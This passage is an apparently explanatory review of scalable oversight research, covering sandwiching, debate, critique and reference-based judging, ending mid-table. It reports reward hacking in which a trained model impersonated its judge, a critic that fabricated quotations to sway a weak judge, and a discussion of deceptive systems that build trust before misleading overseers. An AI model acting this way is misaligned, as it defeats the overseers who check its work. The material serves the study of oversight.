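This strategy alone could account for the pairs' score. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. The expected score is 57%, which matches the participants' actual score without help. If the participant instead uses the model's answer in place of every guess, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score rises to about 76%. That is almost exactly what the pairs achieved, and it doesn't require the participant to check anything the model wrote. The match does not prove that participants worked this way,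 and the calculation assumes that they could tell which answers they knew and that the model did as well on the remaining questions as it did overall.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the original conversations. If careful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might have led to better answers. On MMLU, however, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because hard questions would produce both longer conversations and more mistakes under any strategy. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. Prior knowledge also cannot explain much of the gain there, because the answers were in a story that participants had not read.

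### Two experiments on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers, and the model chose the correct one 75% of the time. The participants knew only that it was usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered one question from each subject, then discussed each question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half saw the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. Those who saw both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. An unplanned analysis found that people who saw them were more accurate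 when the model was wrong.

Each participant saw exactly one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants corrected it. Their overall accuracy implies that they also ended up without the right answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model had been right. They therefore got fewer questions right than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's written answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems. Half of them also received lists of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. People with the lists scored 73% and people without them scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting every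 answer.

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer during their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. This was also true of the 39 people who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Confirming any part of an answer may have increased trust in the whole. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in a single word. Much of GPT-4's explanation dealt with the parts that the options shared, so a participant could have confirmed everything it said about those parts without learning which option was right.

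The suggested lines of research were also poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert. Another ten people, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73% as well. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, which shows that much of the necessary information was available online. Ten people are too few to show whether seeing the model's answer had held back the participants in the main experiment.

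Both experiments used very simple methods and models that are now obsolete. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results have little bearing on whether scalable oversight in general is promising.

### Doing better than deference

Recchia and colleagues argue that a method of oversight should at least beat deference, which means accepting whatever the model answers. This is easier in many experiments because the experimenter makes the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so deference scores only 50%. Real overseers usually face a model that is right much more often than that.

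Suppose a model answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 850 right. Deference scores 85%. An overseer who catches 60 of the 150 errors but also overturns 85 of the right answers ends up with 825 correct, or 82.5%. In general, let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the overseer corrects, and $h$ the share of its right answers that the overseer overturns. The overseer beats deference only if

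$$(1-a)\,c > a\,h$$

When the system is 85% accurate, the overseer must be at least 5.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering that accuracy. The table shows how this requirement becomes stricter as the system's accuracy rises, assuming the overseer always corrects 40% of errors.

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected, per 1,000 answers | Share of right answers the overseer can overturn and still break even |
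|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100 of 250 | 13.3% |
| 85% | 60 of 150 | 7.1% |
| 95% | 20 of 50 | 2.1% |

On questions with more than two options the requirement is stricter, because rejecting a wrong answer does not reveal the right one. Accuracy counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, and by that measure an overseer who cannot beat deference only adds work. But deference accepts every wrong answer. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may with drug doses, the overseer in the example could be worth having despite scoring 82.5%.

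Newer models have not made it easier to do better than deferring to the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. The model scored 68.9% and the participants' majority vote scored 49.9%. Using each side's confidence to choose between the two answers raised the score to only 69.3%. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, people who saw its two likeliest answers with explanations scored 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model, a difference of less than one question. These participants improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions.

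Help from a model can even reduce the number of errors people catch. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. Groups of three people scored 62.5% without help and Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%, but the groups and the model made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%. When people saw up to three candidate answers from the model, their overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Claude had got wrong, where an overseer's corrections are needed. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models do badly.

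People working with a model do sometimes outperform the model alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for a court ruling against an absent party met a series of requirements. They did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement when they worked without it, but with its help they did better than the assistant on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes. The form of help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on a model when they saw its verdicts and explanations, but not when they saw only the evidence it had collected.

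### Non-experts who know what they want

A non-expert may struggle both to tell a model what to do and to check its work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, studied this problem in software development. Someone who asks for a recipe-sharing website may have firm preferences about accounts, search and layout but not know how to write a specification that covers them.

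Their system divides the request into a tree of smaller decisions. For each in turn, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also reply that a question doesn't matter to them or that they don't understand it. The system updates the tree after each group of answers and finally writes a requirements document that a coding model can follow.

To measure success, Zhou and colleagues wrote 37 target documents based on real websites and had an LLM judge count how many of each target's requirements appeared in the new document. The table compares the system with coding tools that wrote the document straight from the initial request, and with an ordinary conversation.

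| Model writing the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues' headline figure, a 54% improvement, comes from comparing the last two columns for Gemini. Ordinary conversation had made Gemini's documents worse than no conversation. Compared with no conversation, the improvement is 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

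In these tests, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert user and could draw on the target document when it answered questions. One real non-expert also tried the system on ten cases. The documents matched the targets better as the questions went on, but this test included no ordinary conversation for comparison. The results suggest that structured questions help a user convey preferences, but they do not show that a non-expert can recognise a bad specification, because the simulated user already had access to the right one. For example, a non-expert website owner can decide which features the site should have without being able to judge whether its password storage is secure.

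Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions. When they penalised it for questions the simulated user didn't care about, the average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding a reward based on the target documents raised the score to 0.559, but this reward breaks Cotra's rule because it uses the expert's assessment in training.

### A weak model as the non-expert

In artificial sandwiching, a model replaces the non-expert. A weaker model, or one that can see only part of a text, tries to oversee a stronger one, and an answer key or a third model scores the outcome. Researchers can then test a new method in hours, while recruiting and training people usually takes weeks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a weak judge of this kind to compare debate with simpler ways of labelling a stronger model's answers for training.

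Using a weaker model in place of a person makes the experiment faster but less realistic. If the two models differ only in ability and both try to give correct answers, the weaker one can do best by copying the stronger one, and researchers learn nothing about oversight. They therefore have to create a conflict, for example by instructing the stronger model to defend a wrong answer. A weak model also has different weaknesses from a person. It doesn't get tired or skip its reading, but it may share the stronger model's misconceptions, as the judges in Kohli's panel often shared each other's. A method may fail with a weak model but work with people, or the reverse, so promising results need repeating with human participants.

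### When no expert knows more than the model

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and on many subjects they are becoming hard to find. In 2022, the estimated expert score on MMLU was more than 20 points above the model's. By late 2025, the best models outscored PhD-level specialists on the AI Security Institute's biology and chemistry questions. Researchers can still use questions that an experiment or a program can settle, but these leave out most professional judgement. They can also hide a text from the non-experts, but this tests only access to information.

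Even a clear success with today's models may not last as they improve if it depends on the person knowing things the model doesn't. In the MMLU calculation above, a person who knew 43% of the answers added about 18 points to a model that scored 57%. With a model that scored 95%, the same knowledge would add about two points if the model's mistakes were spread evenly, and nothing if the model already knew everything the person did. The benefit of finding quotations in a story might last longer, since it depends on the text rather than on knowledge the model lacks.

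Experiments with games also suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap between overseer and system grows. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes a result from Engels and colleagues, who tested chains in which each overseer helps to supervise a slightly stronger one. Success rates were below 52% when the final system's rating was 400 points above the first overseer's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as these chains, in production.

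### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

Nobody had trained or told the models in Bowman's and Recchia's experiments to mislead the participants, which made the models' mistakes easier to catch. Recchia and colleagues examined the 72 conversations after which a participant had corrected the model. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, the participant had noticed contradictions, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. A model that was deceiving people competently would avoid contradicting itself and leave out facts that would expose the deception. An honest model with a consistent misconception would be just as hard to catch by looking for contradictions.

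Experiments with advisers who must defend a wrong answer come closer to testing deception. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews earlier studies in which people questioned a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the questioners' mistakes arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. But these advisers only had to win one argument. A deceptive system in real use could give reliable answers for months and mislead its overseers only where it mattered, when its good record would make them more likely to trust it.

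A failure with an honest model is therefore more informative than a success. If people cannot find accidental errors after 20 minutes of research, they will probably not find errors that a capable system is trying to hide. People who do find the accidental errors could still miss hidden ones. Researchers could test this by training the model to raise the score non-experts give its work while lowering the score experts give it. If the experts still approved of the work, that would be much better evidence that the method could withstand deception.

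## Debate and critique before a less capable judge

Debate lets a judge use the knowledge of two equally capable opponents, who can each find the other's errors and have a reason to point them out. For example, a judge who could not find a bug in a program can follow an objection that names an input that makes the program return the wrong result. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that training models to win debates would make them truthful. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, explain that this works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

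A single critique is a version of debate that takes fewer resources. One model answers a question, a second gives one assessment of whether the answer is correct and why, and the judge then accepts or rejects the answer.

In consultancy, the judge has only one adviser, the consultant, who argues for a single answer and usually takes questions. In most experiments the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to say whatever its raters will believe. Because the consultant knows as much as a debater but faces no opponent, comparing consultancy with debate shows what the opponent adds.

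An opponent adds little if the judge cannot tell a sound objection from a false one. If one model warns that two drugs interact dangerously and the other denies it, a judge who knows no pharmacology is like Goldman's layperson, who must choose between two experts.

### Debates about a hidden text

Early successes came from debates about stories that the judge had not read. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software marked genuine quotations. Judges chose the correct answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the two methods did equally well.

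In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by generating several arguments and picking the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues caution that their debates depended on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Like other experiments that hide a text from the judge, theirs mainly show that debate can supply missing information.

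Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, only three of which came with a text hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Where there was a hidden text, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering alone, though all of them did better still when they could read the text themselves. Where nothing was hidden, as in mathematics and graduate-level science, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little, Gemini Pro 1.0's gain could have been chance, and Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone.

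Debate had a clearer advantage when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, judges tended to accept its choice whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong choices much more often, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

### People and models judging unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on judges who lacked knowledge of the subject, not just access to a document. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false, about ten developments that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers.

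Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair of statements, one true and one false, for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it supported exploratory research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

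The study analysed judgements from 507 people in five conditions. In the two main conditions, participants chose a statement, either read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at first, then misled | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
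| Average confidence before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

Debate mostly moved people towards the truth. Consultancy moved about as many people towards the truth as away from it, as it would if people tended to believe whichever side they heard, yet it raised their confidence more than debate did.

The final scores are weaker evidence than these changes of mind. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score of 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, or than the 39 out of 80 after consultancy. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy on the related claim was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate, but this difference could also be chance.

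Carro and colleagues got their highest accuracy, 65.3%, from weighted voting. After the experiment, they formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and gave more weight to the votes of more confident members. The same method gave 45.8% when they applied it to the members' answers from before the debate. Most of this improvement came from the debate itself, since individual members gained 13 points on average. A simple majority vote after the debate reached 62.5%, only two fewer correct groups than weighted voting. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

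The team gave the same debates to LLM judges that scored lower than the debaters on standard tests. The table shows the accuracy of six of these judges.

| LLM judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

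Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Every model in the table except Gemma finished far ahead of the people, although the study's title could suggest that people are better judges than models. The models that finished ahead already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from debate and could be talked out of many right answers.

To create more room for improvement, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true general belief about the topic in half the cases and a false one in the other half. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made little difference to the other three large models. Assigning beliefs imitates ignorance imperfectly, because a model that keeps its assigned belief may only be following instructions.

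Panels of LLM judges did not solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the copies to agree lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

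The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no specialist checked them. The claims were short and simple. A participant who had heard of Concorde could settle the supersonic question without further expertise, but people can rarely judge a medical or legal opinion with so little knowledge.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied judges that had all the information they needed but might not be able to work out the answer. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a second copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. After two rounds of argument, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue against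 its own conclusion.

The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A program could grade every solution. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, which weighs accuracy on right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts where its verdict was correct.

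| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
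| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Of the five changes, only the top three gains are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points, mainly because consultancy improved. In the three pairs that benefited, false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

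Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions:

- The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the two pairs without a benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this.
- The judge must check the critic's objections and not merely repeat them. With a critic present, gpt-oss-20B often summarised what the critic had said without testing it.

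In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage was not enough on its own. On programming tasks, adding a second consultant as another advocate did not bring the benefit that a critic did.

Where debate worked, judges came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1 without surpassing it. In effect, they relied on the critic to spot errors, so an error the critic misses will probably get past the judge too.

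Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges' macro-F1 showed no statistically significant change, and in the three pairs that benefited, the judges gave the same verdict as before on 94% to 99% of solutions. For labelling a single answer, one independent critique is therefore nearly as good as a full debate and takes less compute.

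Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. The task may also matter, because both logic pairs benefited but only one of the three code pairs did.

The judge must be able to check objections, which is also easier in programming than in most professions. A judge can trace a program on the input that the critic names. In law, a judge without access to the rulings cannot check a critic's claim that a court has overruled a precedent.

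### Letting the models settle their disagreement

The judge has less to check if the models resolve their differences first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In disagreement resolution, the models looked for exactly where they disagreed, discussed it for up to five turns, and could adopt each other's answer. A much weaker model then read the exchange and gave the final answer.

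| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did no better than choosing between the models' two answers at random, which would score 50%. It did worse than letting each model give its reasons separately.

In a comparison of judges of different ability, the weakest scored 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, while stronger judges scored about three points lower. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful evidence from an argument that only confuses weaker judges.

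But the weak judges contributed little to the accuracy, which depended almost entirely on whether the two stronger models agreed on the correct answer. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which the study calls an agreement trap, the judge almost always accepted it.

Deferring to the better model of each pair would again have been slightly more accurate than discussion, since that model was right on 64.6% of the questions before any discussion, compared with 62.1% after it. An overseer who knew from past results which model was usually better could have skipped the discussion. The result varied by pair. Discussion beat the better model for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 (67.6% against 64.9%) but fell well short of it for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% against 64.4%).

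Disagreement resolution also assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. The questions selected left out errors that both models shared, which are the errors a second model is least able to expose.

### Training against a weaker judge

A model that learns from a judge's verdicts has many chances to discover what the judge will wrongly accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the answer key only to measure the results.

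Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received a higher reward the less the judge approved of the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and roughly held there. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. The lack of a decline matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

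The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error or to build the long, obfuscated arguments that worry theorists. When the team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, the critic often made up quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge.

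Mathematics has checkable steps, and the training team expects persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise in subjects without them.

### Why the results differ

Khan's LLM judges gained 28 points from debate, whereas most of Carro's gained nothing. The most likely reason is that Carro's judges knew more beforehand. Khan's judges were asked about a story they had not read, and without debate they did about as well as guessing. Carro's large models already got at least 84% of the claims right. Carro's human participants, like Khan's judges, knew little about the subject beforehand, and the debate contained facts that were new to them.

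The size of the capability gap may also matter. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately less capable than the debaters. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too similar to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn from it, and Gemma too weak to evaluate its arguments. Human judges do not fit this pattern well, because they presumably knew the least relative to the debaters and still benefited. Elasky and colleagues propose more specific conditions that could explain both cases, but Carro's team did not measure whether its judges checked what they read.

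The results conflict partly because the experiments compare debate with different kinds of consultant. Debate more easily outperforms a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time than one who defends its own best answer, as in the code and logic experiments. The second kind is more useful to the judge and more like an ordinary assistant. Assigning sides also guarantees that one debater argues for something false, while a critic who may agree with a correct solution has no need to invent objections. In the earlier sandwiching experiment by Recchia and colleagues, arguments for both answers brought no reliable overall benefit, but the arguments came from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model.

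The human studies also differ on who benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged statements about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate again led to more accurate judgements, but mainly among people who already accepted the scientific consensus. In Carro's experiment, people who started with a false general belief improved by 24 points and the others by 9. Most people had firm opinions about COVID-19 by 2025 and few have any about exascale computing, so debate may correct people more easily when they don't already hold a firm opinion. Those who began with a true belief in Carro's study also had less room to improve.

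Rebuttals made no difference in the code and logic experiments, but they helped in training when the judge was very weak. In the experiments without training, the critic was free to agree and made few false accusations, so the proposer had little to rebut. A critic trained to win against a weak judge learned to bluff, so the judge needed to hear the proposer's reply. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that rebuttals gave no advantage in training with the stronger judge.

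## Giving the overseer sources and reference answers

An overseer who lacks the facts to check an answer may be able to look them up. Developers can also supply a reference answer or use retrieval, which means searching for relevant documents and passing them to the overseer. The overseer must still know what to look for, which source applies to the case, and whether the conclusion follows from the facts.

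### People with a search engine

In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues tested how much a search engine helps capable people answer questions outside their field. Specialists wrote 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Other specialists in the same field answered about 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

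A search can supply a definition or formula, but the searcher still has to recognize that it applies. For example, someone predicting the product of an unfamiliar reaction can look up each reagent without learning which part of this particular molecule it will attack. The question writers also tried to produce questions that a search would not solve, so the low score does not apply to specialist questions in general. AI models have since scored higher than the experts on this test.

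Searching helps more when people judge news stories. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how misleading 368 articles were. One group only read each article, while another also had to search for evidence and link to the best they found. The correlation between one worker's ratings and a journalist's was 0.46 without searching and 0.52 with it, compared with 0.65 between two journalists. The benefit grew when the researchers averaged many workers' ratings. About 15 workers who had searched predicted a journalist's ratings as well as three other journalists did, while even 54 workers who had not searched did worse than two journalists.

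Some of this difference may come from who took part, because the search task lost more people during recruitment and those who stayed may have been more careful. But it makes sense that searching helps here, since other outlets usually cover the same events and a reader needs little training to recognise a report that contradicts the article.

Even on everyday subjects, people with a search engine can judge claims badly. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowd workers searched for evidence on statements about COVID-19 and placed each in one of six categories, from "true" to "pants on fire". In the first round, they chose the same category as professional fact-checkers for 13% to 21% of statements, depending on the workers' political views. Random choice would give about 17%. Exact agreement is a harsh measure, because it treats confusing "false" with "pants on fire" as a complete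 failure, and the workers' average ratings broadly followed the professionals'. Soprano (2023) includes this study in the thesis *In Crowd Veritas* and concludes from a larger series of experiments that non-experts' verdicts often align with experts'.

Workers cited the fact-checking site Snopes more often than any other source, so some of them had access to professional fact-checks. Workers who copied text from the page they cited came only slightly closer to the professionals' verdicts than the others. The researchers also examined 24 statements that workers repeatedly misjudged. Some depended on the exact meaning of a medical term or on knowledge of legislation. For others, workers found nothing relevant and guessed. One claim, that truck drivers had trouble getting food at fast-food restaurants, was hard to check because the problem had passed and newer stories had displaced the old ones.

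Doing their own research does not reliably help people notice that they are on the wrong track, either. In the second sandwiching experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers while researching them online.

Specialists also find this kind of checking difficult. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports that AI agents had written using web search. Working unassisted, the specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known verdicts. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they audited existing verdicts instead of judging each claim once from scratch.

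### A source or a reference answer

Nobody needs to search if the developer already has the source or the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues, whose judge overlooked the error about the cost of adding a second floor, compared giving the judge a source with giving it a correct answer. One test used 500 questions, each with a correct and a false answer. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, always saw the question and the answer under review. Another test used sentences from news summaries, with the original article as the source and a summary written by a person as the reference. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5.

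| Extra material the judge saw | Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

The reference helped most on the questions. Part of its advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

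On the summaries, the reference didn't help by itself, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it had both. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because a reference summary is just one of many acceptable summaries. If it leaves out a true detail, the judge may treat that detail as an error.

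Much professional work, like a summary, can be done well in more than one way. A treatment plan can differ from an expert's plan and still be sound, so a judge that compares the two may reject good work. In the Greek bar exam test, lawyers marked which parts of the reference a correct answer must cover, which reduced this problem for the stronger judges.

The results on summaries and questions each come from one dataset and one judge, although three runs of each gave nearly the same figures. Kumar and colleagues, of the company Hosho, ran the reference test on questions as an exploration after their planned experiments. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

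The source document helped all three judges tested. On 1,100 claims from 11 collections, they scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without it and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

### Finding the right passage

A judge may need only a small part of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers from the collection that includes the second-floor example. They gave the judge the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it had the full source, but made slightly more false complaints. With the whole source, the judge made about 14% fewer false complaints if the researchers numbered the sentences and had it cite one to support each complaint.

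This saves reading, but somebody must still find the right document. Kumar and colleagues' judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer with the right document, 12.4 with no document, and 20.9 with a document of similar length that belonged to another question. Hiding the right document among up to ten irrelevant ones reduced the share of errors the judge found by only two to five percentage points. Irrelevant material therefore seems most harmful when the right source is missing.

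Judges can also struggle to use long sources. On one set of summaries of long documents, adding the full source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Asking the judge to restate the source first lowered accuracy to 0.665, even though most restatements were faithful.

### Judges that search for themselves

Search-based fact checkers look for evidence automatically. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits a long answer into individual facts and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then drops facts irrelevant to the question and searches the web for evidence to support the rest.

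In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges a search tool based on SAFE and other tools that run code. They tested the search tool on pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o chose the sound answer 63% of the time without search and 81% with it. With a more detailed prompt, which also told GPT-4o to write its own answer for comparison, it scored 78% without search, and search added only two points. Non-expert human raters chose the sound answer 77% of the time when they did not call a tie.

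Running code helped more. On difficult programming problems, the judge with the detailed prompt chose the correct program 38% of the time without the code tool and 72% of the time with it. Without the tool, all the judges tended to prefer the wrong program, perhaps because GPT-4 had written it and the judges were related models.

Search results need more interpretation than failed tests, which are easy to recognise. SAFE runs five searches for each fact and considers the top three results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which two searches returned the same one-sentence biography of the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla. SAFE then marked a fact about him as unsupported, although other evidence supported it. Findeis and colleagues' tool also relies on the LLM's judgement of what it finds online.

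Checking one fact at a time suits short, self-contained claims better than research reports, where a claim may depend on the rest of the document. Huang and colleagues built an agent that checks claims at the level of the whole document, and it outperformed existing fact checkers on their test.

### When the judge does not believe the reference

A reference answer is useful only if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this on 13 LLM judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. They told the judges to grade against the reference, so an answer that matched a wrong reference should have counted as correct. Half the answers matched, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows how accurately four of the judges graded answers to science questions when the wrong reference was either taken at random from another question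 or chosen to be plausible.

| Judge | Correct reference | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
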